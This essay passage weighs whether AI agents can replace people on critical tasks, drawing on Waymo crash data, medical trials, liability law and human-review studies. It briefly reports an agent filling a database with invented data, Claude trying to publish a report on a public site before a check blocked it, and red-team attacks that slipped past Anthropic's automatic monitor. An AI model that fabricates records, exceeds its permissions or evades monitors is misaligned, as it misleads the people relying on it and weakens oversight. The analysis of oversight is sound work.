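CrowdStrike had no such pause. Its new file made the program on customers' computers try to read a 21st item of data when only 20 existed. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st place. More than eight million computers crashed, or over 100,000 for every minute the update was available. The company now first releases such updates to small groups of computers and watches for trouble. This would probably have caught the July fault, which crashed computers soon after they received the file, but it wouldn't catch a fault that appears only later, such as on the last day of the tax year.

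Central control also makes mistakes easier to stop and trace once someone has noticed them. The company can stop every copy of the agent with one command, provided the agent has no access to the switch, and then search the records for every payment with the same error. A manager looking for the same misunderstanding among clerks would have to ask each of them, and some wouldn't know that they had it. The records need to come from separate software, though, because an agent can fill a database with invented data, as Replit's assistant did. For payments that the company can recover, easier tracing may well make up for the agent's greater speed. If the mistakes were drug doses, the same search could identify the patients harmed but couldn't undo the harm.

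### Failures that existing checks may miss

Organisations design their checks around the mistakes people make. A pharmacist looks for misplaced decimal points and confusions between drugs with similar names because doctors have made those mistakes for decades. An agent might instead use another patient's kidney results and calculate a dose that looks plausible. If the agent and the doctor make errors equally often, but the pharmacist misses half of the agent's errors and one in ten of the doctor's, five times as many wrong doses will get through from the agent as from the doctor.

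*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) offers some evidence that people and models find different cases hard. People and four AI models judged whether images of supposed legal evidence were synthetic. The models tended to be right and wrong on the same images, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.84 between models. The correlation between people and any one model was only 0.26 to 0.34. So a person may well spot a mistake that several models would miss. But people can't rely on their own sense of difficulty to decide which cases to check, because the agent may fail on one that looks easy to them.

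Failures that are unfamiliar today may become familiar. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models' mistakes in mathematics clustered more tightly than people's. Once a company knows an agent's typical mistakes, it can design checks for them, but it will have to repeat that work whenever the supplier replaces the model.

In August 2026, two software engineers took opposite views of this problem in on-call work, where someone has to be ready day and night to deal with software failures. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, wants agents to respond first. An agent would investigate each alert, fix what it could and wake an engineer only for something new. It could also follow up thousands of faint warning signs that engineers have no time for. Tane is building a product for this purpose, polylane, and his post contains no error rates. Larger companies are trying similar things. Anthropic's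 *Claude on call* describes how the company uses its own model to respond first when software builds fail, and Google's *AI in SRE* describes agents that take on complex on-call duties under strict governance. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells the model.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) replies that agents will probably fix many problems and then make one worse. Each failed repair changes the system, so the engineers who step in have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did, perhaps while the agent is still making changes. He cites the Air France 447 and Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases where complex control systems behaved unexpectedly and contributed to a disaster. He is predicting such an outage, and he has no data on how often agents make outages worse.

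Much of the disagreement is about permissions. Tane mostly describes agents that write a repair for an engineer to approve, but his plan also lets them make some repairs automatically. Hochstein's scenario requires an agent that can act without approval. Tane suggests starting with read-only access to the noisiest alert and comparing the agent's conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. That is a good test of whether the agent can recognise false alarms, but if the kind of outage Hochstein fears happens once a year, the trial has only about a 4% chance of including one. A company could reduce the danger by letting the agent make only repairs it can reverse and requiring it to stop and call an engineer after the first failed attempt.

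### Who answers for a mistake

When a doctor makes a serious mistake, the hospital can fire them and the medical regulator can strike them off. An AI agent has no job or licence to lose. In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". People are usually responsible for what they can foresee and control. The maker of an ordinary machine decides how it behaves and so is responsible for its defects, while the operator is responsible for misusing it. But a machine that learns can behave in ways that neither of them chose or could have predicted. Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame either of them for that behaviour, and the machine can't take the blame.

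One reply is that using an unpredictable machine is itself a choice. A hospital can foresee that its agent will harm some patients, even if it doesn't know which ones, so its managers are responsible for taking that risk. This closes much of the gap in responsibility, but not all of it. Managers who tested an agent carefully and found it safer than the doctors did nothing wrong, even if a patient later dies from its mistake. But a company can owe compensation without deserving blame, and the law can settle who pays more easily than who is to blame.

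Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking, according to IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*. The airline refused to pay and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's information. In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Sean Callagy, a lawyer and AI company co-founder who wrote the article, notes that the ruling applies only to the two parties.

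This was also an easy case because the chatbot only gave information, Moffatt had screenshots, and the airline ran the website. A patient given a wrong dose by a hospital's agent would first have to find out whom to sue if one company made the model, another built the agent and a third supplied the pump.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive should help some victims. Its rules are due to apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective product doesn't have to prove the maker was careless. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proving one would be excessively difficult.

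The directive covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, so it won't help a supplier who loses money because an agent paid the wrong account. A mistake also doesn't always count as a defect, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The maker of a dosing agent that harms half as many patients as doctors do could argue that the agent is not defective. If courts agreed, premise B2 would become a legal defence, and some patients the agent harmed would get nothing from its maker.

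Liability is also worth little if the company at fault can't pay, and insurance works less well when failures are shared. Suppose an insurer covers the 1,000 hospitals and pays £100,000 for each day a hospital's system is down. Claims average £36.5 million a year whether failures are independent or shared. If they are independent, claims will be between about £33 million and £40 million in 95% of years, so the insurer can safely charge slightly more than the average. If all failures come from one shared fault, the insurer pays nothing in 69% of years and at least £100 million in the rest. It must then hold much larger reserves and charge for them, or exclude shared faults from the policy, which would leave the hospitals uninsured when all their systems fail at once.

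Firing someone rarely compensates the victim, but it warns other staff and stops that person from repeating the mistake. Liability can similarly warn companies that make or use agents, if they expect to pay more in damages than they save. Withdrawing an agent prevents repetition more thoroughly than firing a worker, because it removes every copy. But a hospital that no longer has the staff to do the work may be reluctant to switch the agent off.

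Neither liability nor insurance gives the victim a person who can explain a decision and regret it. A named manager can do part of this. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, Daria Hvizdalova of the software company Make says, "If nobody's name is on it, it shouldn't be running." The article adds that this person must have the authority to change or suspend the agent's work. In the same article, Jerry Caviston, chief executive of the software company Archive360, argues that the organisation using an agent must answer for how it is used. His argument is reasonable, but it also suits software companies because it leaves more responsibility with their customers.

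Holding people accountable doesn't work especially well either. A hospital can discipline a doctor only for a mistake that someone discovers, and the researchers in Massachusetts had to search thousands of patients' records to find the harm they counted. When someone does discover a mistake, the blame often falls on the last person involved, and firing that person won't fix a confusing form or a staff shortage. Good records could make an agent's mistakes easier to trace than a doctor's, but the hospital or the supplier would hold those records, and the patient may be about to sue one of them. The directive's disclosure rule helps only a patient who already has enough facts to make a plausible claim.

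## Whether a human check makes an agent safe enough

One way to keep somebody answerable for an agent's mistakes is to have a person approve each action before it takes effect, which engineers call having a human in the loop. For example, an agent prepares a payment and a clerk releases it. If the person reliably stops the agent's mistakes, premise A3 is false, because a check available today closes the gap.

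### What a reviewer needs

Suppose a pharmacist must approve the doses an agent proposes. She needs time to think about each one, and she needs the patient's weight and kidney results, preferably from the record rather than the agent's summary. She has to know enough to recognise a bad dose. She also needs the authority to refuse it without a manager complaining about delays, and few enough cases that she can give the last one of the day as much attention as the first.

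A reviewer who lacks time or information may provide no protection. In ITPro, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware says that employees with a long queue and little explanation will "just click through", and will then take the blame for a decision the system had effectively made. In the same article, Daria Hvizdalova says that if people approve 99% of the AI's proposals, they are probably rubber-stamping them.

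A reviewer's approval rate is too simple a test of how good the reviewer is. If an agent is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of its actions. To find out whether a reviewer catches mistakes, someone has to insert some deliberately and count how many the reviewer stops.

### An experiment with dangerous commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask for permission before each command unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's engineers noticed that people stop paying close attention after many such requests, which *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approved 97% of the requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

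For the experiment, a research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request on the tester's screen. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

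Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was replacing human approval with an automatic check. The testers also had no work of their own at stake, so a developer guarding a live database might read more carefully. But these caveats are unlikely to fully explain the decline over a session, which is what one would expect from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

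Anthropic reports a similar pattern among ordinary users, who start 25% of interactive sessions with approvals switched off. However, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a job, compared with 3% of single commands. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but they show that people do object when the agent asks about something they care about.

People also approve fewer actions themselves as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports from an earlier Anthropic study that new users let Claude Code approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by the time they had completed 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints the study, includes Anthropic's caution that some users may only be changing a default setting that never suited them.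 Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have moved from approving every step to watching for trouble.

### Watching a machine that rarely fails

People struggle to keep watch when problems are rare. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this difficulty in factories and aircraft cockpits, citing experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making them write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can replace the person watching, but someone still has to notice when the alarm is broken.

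Bainbridge also wrote that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." A factory installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, but then asks the operator to make sure the computer is doing it properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

An operator who only watches also gets worse at the work. Yet by the time the operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job calls for more skill than normal. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift. A hospital could similarly have the pharmacist work out a few doses a day before seeing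 the agent's answers.

*Ironies of Automation* is a short argument based on other people's studies, and approving individual payments differs from watching a dial. The best-known recent evidence on loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months after, they used the tool for only some examinations, and found at least one adenoma in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

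That is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 95% range from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they didn't assign the periods at random, so the season or some other change in the patients could explain part of it. The doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, about as often as before, but these were so rare that the study could easily have missed a difference. The tool also has benefits, since detection was 8.1 points higher with AI switched on across 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite.

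A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after it was taken away. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of patients before and 27.2% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using the tool, but kept no clear benefit after it was removed.

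The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other patients when their unaided detection fell, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. This fits one explanation from the Polish team, reported by Scientific American, that constant use of such tools leaves doctors less motivated and less focused. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a small lasting decline, and three of its less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

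A temporary effect would still matter to a hospital with a dosing agent. The pharmacist who has to catch the agent's mistakes uses the agent every day, so her position is closer to the Polish doctors'. But neither study directly tested people approving an agent's decisions, because the doctors looked for growths themselves and the tool only pointed some out.

### Whether people improve on the agent's decisions

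Rakesh Jain of Mass General Brigham wanted a doctor's judgment involved even where an agent was more accurate than the doctor. Experiments suggest that involving a person in such cases can make decisions less accurate. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision.

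The results depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time and people 55%. When they worked together and people had the final say, accuracy was 69%, 4 points lower than the AI alone. When the task was classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

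A human check helps most on tasks that people do better than the agent, which are also the tasks where a company has the least reason to use an agent. As agents improve, giving a human reviewer the final decision becomes more likely to make results worse on average.

Most of the AI in those experiments is now obsolete, so the same team has repeated the exercise with generative AI, the kind that today's agents use. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers and find much the same pattern. They report differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, enough to lift an average performer to about the 70th percentile. But they fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35, enough to drop an average performer to about the 36th percentile.

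The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments. AI agents did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a job, but the researchers caution that other features of those experiments may explain this.

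The experiments also measured average performance, including speed and quality. A reviewer could lower an agent's average by overruling some correct answers and still be worth having if they stopped the one answer in a thousand that would be disastrous. For critical tasks, preventing rare disasters may be a better reason to have a reviewer than raising the average, but these averages can't show whether reviewers prevent them.

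### Too many actions to check

Even an excellent reviewer is useful only for the cases they have time to see. Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, argued at Fortune's Brainstorm Tech conference in June 2026 that this rules out human approval for much of what agents will do. DraftKings handles trillions of transactions. "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops," he said (Oreskovic, 2026, *How to run a company*). If a careful reviewer can handle 50 actions a day, a company whose agents take a million actions a day needs 20,000 reviewers.

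Maybury is right that nobody can approve every action at that scale, but that doesn't make the unapproved actions safe. He could fairly reply that no person approves each transaction today, so by the standard of premise B2 the lack of a reviewer is nothing new. But ordinary payment software follows fixed rules that engineers can test in advance, while an agent may handle the same request differently tomorrow.

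Bainbridge considered a similar problem, in which failures happen too fast for an operator to respond. She wrote that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. By that reasoning, a volume too large to check can be a reason not to use an agent, though a much weaker one for a betting site than for a hospital.

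Diya Jolly, head of product and technology at the accounting-software company Xero, made a more useful distinction at the same conference. She said a company can let an agent go "pretty far" on a task with a definite answer, because it can test the results, but that it is hard to remove the person when a decision requires judgment. For example, software can confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, but not that a lunch was a business expense.

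Jolly's line shows where a machine can do the checking, but not how much harm a mistake would do. A machine can check the amount of a tax payment, but a wrong payment may be slow to recover, so the check has to run before the money leaves. A reply to a complaint takes judgment, but the company can send a correction the next day. The hardest tasks require judgment and can't be undone, such as setting a dose for a patient with several illnesses. A hospital most needs a person to check these tasks, but it has no list of correct answers to show whether that person is catching the agent's mistakes.

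### Fifty reviews or a thousand

Suppose a company's agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 50 of them irreversible, and gets 1% of the 1,000 wrong. A reviewer catches 90% of mistakes when checking 50 actions a day but only 40% when checking 1,000. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the irreversible actions contain half a mistake a day on average. A reviewer who checked all 1,000 actions would miss an average of 0.3 irreversible mistakes and 5.7 reversible ones a day. A reviewer who checked only the irreversible actions would miss 0.05 irreversible mistakes a day, but all 9.5 reversible ones would go through.

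| Who reviews what | Reversible mistakes let through per day | Irreversible mistakes let through per day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews anything | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| One person reviews all 1,000 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 6 |
| One person reviews only the 50 irreversible actions | 9.5 | 0.05 | 9.55 |
| Twenty people review 50 actions each | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |

A single reviewer who checks every action stops more mistakes in total than one who checks only irreversible actions, but lets through an irreversible mistake about every three days instead of every 20. Checking only irreversible actions is better if an irreversible mistake does at least 15 times as much harm as a reversible one. A fatal dose easily does that much more harm than a wrong refund, but an irreversible payment may not do that much more harm than a reversible one of similar size.

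These numbers hold only if irreversible actions go wrong as often as the rest. If irreversible actions are harder and account for five of the ten daily mistakes, selective review lets through 0.5 irreversible mistakes a day instead of 3, and 5.5 mistakes in total instead of 6. If they are simpler and never go wrong, selective review catches nothing and all ten mistakes get through. A company has to measure which of its agent's actions go wrong to know which case applies.

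Reviewing only irreversible actions requires knowing in advance which ones they are. If five of 50 irreversible actions are wrongly labelled reversible, nobody reviews those five, and the number of irreversible mistakes that get through nearly doubles, to 0.095 a day. That is still less than a third of what one tired reviewer would let through. Someone other than the agent should do the labelling, since an agent that misunderstands an action may also mislabel it.

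The 40% catch rate may also be too high, since Anthropic's testers caught about 5% after 50 requests. At 5%, reviewing all 1,000 actions would stop one mistake every two days.

Selective review leaves the 9.5 reversible mistakes, whose harm stays small only if someone finds and corrects them. A second person could check a random 50 of the other 950 actions each day. With a 90% catch rate, they would have a 36% chance of finding at least one mistake on a given day and a 96% chance within a week. This sampling can't stop a particular mistake, but it can reveal a pattern before it has gone on for months. Anthony Moisant of the job-listings company Indeed recommended a similar practice at Brainstorm Tech, constantly testing whether AI processes produce the intended results.

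### Automatic checks and delays

Software can check every action without getting tired. The simplest software check, a fixed limit such as a maximum dose, stops only the mistakes that someone anticipated.

Anthropic's automatic check uses an AI model to judge each action before it happens. In one case at the company, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, but the check blocked it. When Anthropic gave the check the same dangerous commands as the 1,053 testers, it stopped 937 of the commands, or 89%, and its catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Willison agrees that this is better than constant approval requests but points out that 11% of the commands would still have gone through. Anthropic doesn't say how many safe commands the check blocked in the experiment, so the 89% doesn't show how well it tells dangerous commands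 from safe ones.

Adding a human reviewer to the automatic check would have helped very little in Anthropic's experiment. The automatic check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the automatic check's, the testers would have caught about 16.

The same overlap would matter for the agent with 50 irreversible actions a day. An automatic check that stops 89% of its mistakes would let through one irreversible mistake about every 18 days. Adding a fresh reviewer would reduce that to one every six months if the reviewer caught 90% of the remaining mistakes, but only to one every 19 days if the reviewer caught 5%. A company can find out which catch rate is closer to its own by giving its reviewers the cases that its software missed.

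Elena Kvochko, chief executive of Trustguard AI, compared using a second model to a newsroom, where one agent writes and another, the editor, only looks for mistakes. She insisted on separate systems because "you don't want AI to grade its own work" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Agentic AI systems are doing more and more work*). Separation helps, but even models from different companies share errors, so the second model may miss the first one's mistakes.

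A reviewing model also has to withstand people who try to fool it. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions to test Anthropic's check. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. These attacks were meant to find the check's weaknesses, so the miss rate in ordinary work could well be lower.

A delay makes an irreversible action reversible for a while. If a bank holds a large payment for two days and notifies both parties, either can stop it if it is wrong. If they stop half of the wrong payments, the delay halves the number that become permanent, even without a reviewer. Adding a reviewer who tends to catch different ones reduces the number further. But a delay doesn't help if nobody checks during it, and it is unsuitable where waiting does harm, as with an antibiotic for a patient with sepsis.

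Premise A3 therefore holds when a person approves everything an agent does at high volume. It is much weaker when irreversible actions are few and easy to identify, the reviewer has shown they can catch planted mistakes, and software limits the damage from the agent's other actions. Anthropic similarly recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even when its automatic check is on.

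### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's credit or screen job applicants. The makers of these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

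These duties do not apply yet, because the EU postponed their August 2026 start in a law that took effect that July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. The second group would probably include a hospital's dosing agent. Many critical tasks fall outside both groups. For example, an agent that can change an online shop's live database would not normally count as high-risk under the Act.

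Article 14 also doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Otherwise, oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy. The two articles cover most of what the pharmacist needed, including skill and the authority to refuse, but they don't limit the number of cases. A company could train its reviewer, provide a stop button and still send them 1,000 cases a day, though a court might well decide that nobody can oversee a system effectively at that pace.

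## What direct comparisons with people have found

Driverless taxis drive without a person approving each turn, and in the United States the companies that run them must report crashes to the federal government. Driving is therefore the largest direct test of premise B3, which holds that on some tasks agents fail no more often than the existing process. The tests in medicine are smaller, and in most of them a person still makes the final decision. In air traffic control, an AI tool went into national use before lawmakers could find out what standard it had to meet.

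### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. A car can request a remote worker's help with a confusing scene, but otherwise it drives itself. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered 271.3 million miles this way in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone (about 3 instead of 58) and 82% fewer that caused any injury (about 183 instead of 1,024). Because there were so few serious crashes, the true reduction in them could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The range for all injury crashes is narrower, from 79% to 85%. Both ranges account for chance but not for mistakes in the estimate for human drivers.

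| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles collide at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| A pedestrian is hurt | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Only one vehicle is involved | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| A cyclist is hurt | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| A motorcyclist is hurt | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's count includes crashes regardless of fault, even those in which a human driver ran into a stationary Waymo taxi.

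Waymo analyzed the safety of its own cars, which is an obvious reason to question the results. Its researchers published an earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo's summary of that paper, the cars had 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries than human drivers, the same reduction as in the latest figures. Anyone can download the crash reports and repeat the calculation, but the mileage data comes only from Waymo.

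Insurance claims provide another kind of evidence, because insurers have their own records of what human drivers cost them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were still 86% and 90% when compared with people driving recent cars with driver-assistance features, so the age of other people's cars explains very little of the gap. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on the study, so it is only partly independent.

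The best check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, used companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 to assess whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. This matters because companies had to report even trivial bumps, while human drivers often don't report real crashes. Only 159 of the 736 met that standard, and 64 of those involved driverless Waymo taxis.

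Those 64 crashes happened over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million on the same kinds of road. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% range from 60% to 75%. Weighting the human rates to match Waymo's split of miles among the four cities in the study still gives a reduction of about 67%.

Some of Waymo's results were weaker than its averages. Its rate was slightly higher than the human rate in Austin, although that result depends on two crashes. Its crashes involving cyclists were 19% more frequent per mile than human drivers', but there were only three, so the true rate could be anything from about a third of the human rate to nearly four times it. Waymo's later figures for cyclists are much better. No one died in a Waymo crash in the study, but human drivers would have had only about one fatal crash over the same distance,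 so this is hardly evidence that Waymo has fewer.

### Where the comparison could mislead

Critics of such comparisons point out that robotaxis drive on easier roads. Waymo's published benchmarks exclude freeways, where it has driven few miles, and its cities get almost no snow. Teoh and colleagues also left freeways out of the human data. Even so, almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with about 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers had no mileage data by speed limit, so they couldn't correct for this.

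The choice of human benchmark makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo says that average drivers there would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, but Teoh and colleagues put the figure at 1.27. Waymo multiplies the police count by about 1.5 to allow for unreported injuries. This adjustment accounts for the whole difference between the two benchmarks in Phoenix. In San Francisco, most of the remaining difference is probably due to geography, since Waymo gives more weight to the crowded districts where its taxis drive most, while Teoh and colleagues averaged the whole urban area.

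Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, because a driver in those districts faces more hazards than one in the suburbs. But it makes the headline figure depend heavily on a statistical adjustment. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, is 90% below the company's benchmark but only 47% below the one from Teoh and colleagues. The cars look safer than human drivers on either benchmark, so the dispute is over how much safer they are.

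Empty cars also make Waymo's injury record look better. A human-driven car always has someone in it who can be hurt, but 31 of the 64 taxis in the IIHS study were empty when they crashed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint, tried to measure the effect across several companies. In crashes above a certain severity, someone was injured in 28% of crashes with driverless cars and 66% of crashes with human drivers. The driverless figure rose to 44% when only cars with passengers were counted, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap.

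Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment are also down by 82%. This is a good answer. The IIHS figure of 68% doesn't depend on injuries either, because it includes crashes in which nobody was hurt. Putting fewer people at risk is also a benefit, unless the empty trips add a lot of traffic.

Jang's other finding is more troubling because it concerns crash descriptions that the companies write themselves. Jang had an AI model classify these descriptions. In 26 crashes, data on which parts of the vehicles touched showed that the driverless car had struck the other one, but the model classified only seven of them that way from the company's description. Teoh and colleagues relied on the same kind of description, although they had three people classify them, who are perhaps harder to mislead than a model.

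The researchers' results allow a rough check on how much slanted descriptions could matter. By their percentages, police were involved in about 180 of the 736 crashes, compared with the 159 that the researchers judged worth reporting. If they undercounted Waymo's crashes by the same proportion, its rate would still be about 64% lower than the human one. Slanted descriptions would have to hide far more crashes than this to reverse the result.

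Another criticism is that the average driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that it is also legitimate to compare the cars with how well a person could drive. But a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi with a sober professional driver faces a different choice from a city deciding what to allow on its streets. The city should compare robotaxis with the average driver, because the drivers they replace or share the road with include drunk ones.

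### What crash counts leave out

Injury rates leave out dangerous driving that happens not to hurt anyone. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 cars because they sometimes drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin had reported around 20 cases, none of which hurt anyone, and said that some came after Waymo had already updated the software. Many human drivers break the same law, but Waymo's cars share their software, so they shared the fault, and the first update didn't fully fix it.

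The same month, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars were supposed to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came slowly, and taxis stood in intersections and blocked other traffic. Waymo suspended the service. It later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the software could usually handle them. There were too few remote workers to answer the requests quickly because Waymo had staffed for ordinary days, when cars need help at different times.

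Even so, the reduction in injuries stands. On surface streets in these cities, B3's "no more often" holds for Waymo's cars by a wide margin, and the IIHS result makes this hard to dismiss as company publicity. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, who calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". He adds that current data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

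Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state road-safety officials, complains in *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. He is right about the double standard, but his argument applies only to Waymo, because its competitors don't publish enough mileage for anyone to calculate their crash rates.

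### Medicine

In MASAI, the strongest medical trial, a radiologist remained in charge of every case. Two radiologists normally read each breast scan in Sweden. The trial, led by Kristina Lång at Lund University, randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this routine or to one in which an AI system first scored each scan for risk. Only the riskiest scans then went to two radiologists, and the rest to one, who could also see the suspicious areas the system had marked.

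Radiologists in the AI group did about 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. Some of the extra cancers might never have done any harm, so a better test of the new routine is how many women developed a cancer between screenings, after a scan that had seemed clear. This happened to 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could easily be chance, but the result is good evidence that dropping so many second readings didn't cause more missed cancers.

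MASAI is a good example of how to make such comparisons in one respect, because it compared two whole processes instead of one reader and a machine. Its results support letting software decide which scans get a second human reading. It didn't test letting software read scans alone, and it involved only one country and one product.

A study in Kenya tested a system closer to today's agents, because it used a language model. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician decides how to respond. The 2025 study covered nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics, with and without the tool. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

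However, patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. The study may have been too small to detect a benefit, since most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, or the errors the adviser prevented may have been mostly harmless. OpenAI made the model and helped run the study. The study compared people with and without advice, so it can't show how often the model would have been wrong if it had treated the patients itself.

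Utah went further in January 2026, when it began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor's approval. Opioids and other tightly controlled drugs aren't on the list. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system could act alone. A renewal is an easier task than a first prescription, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it.

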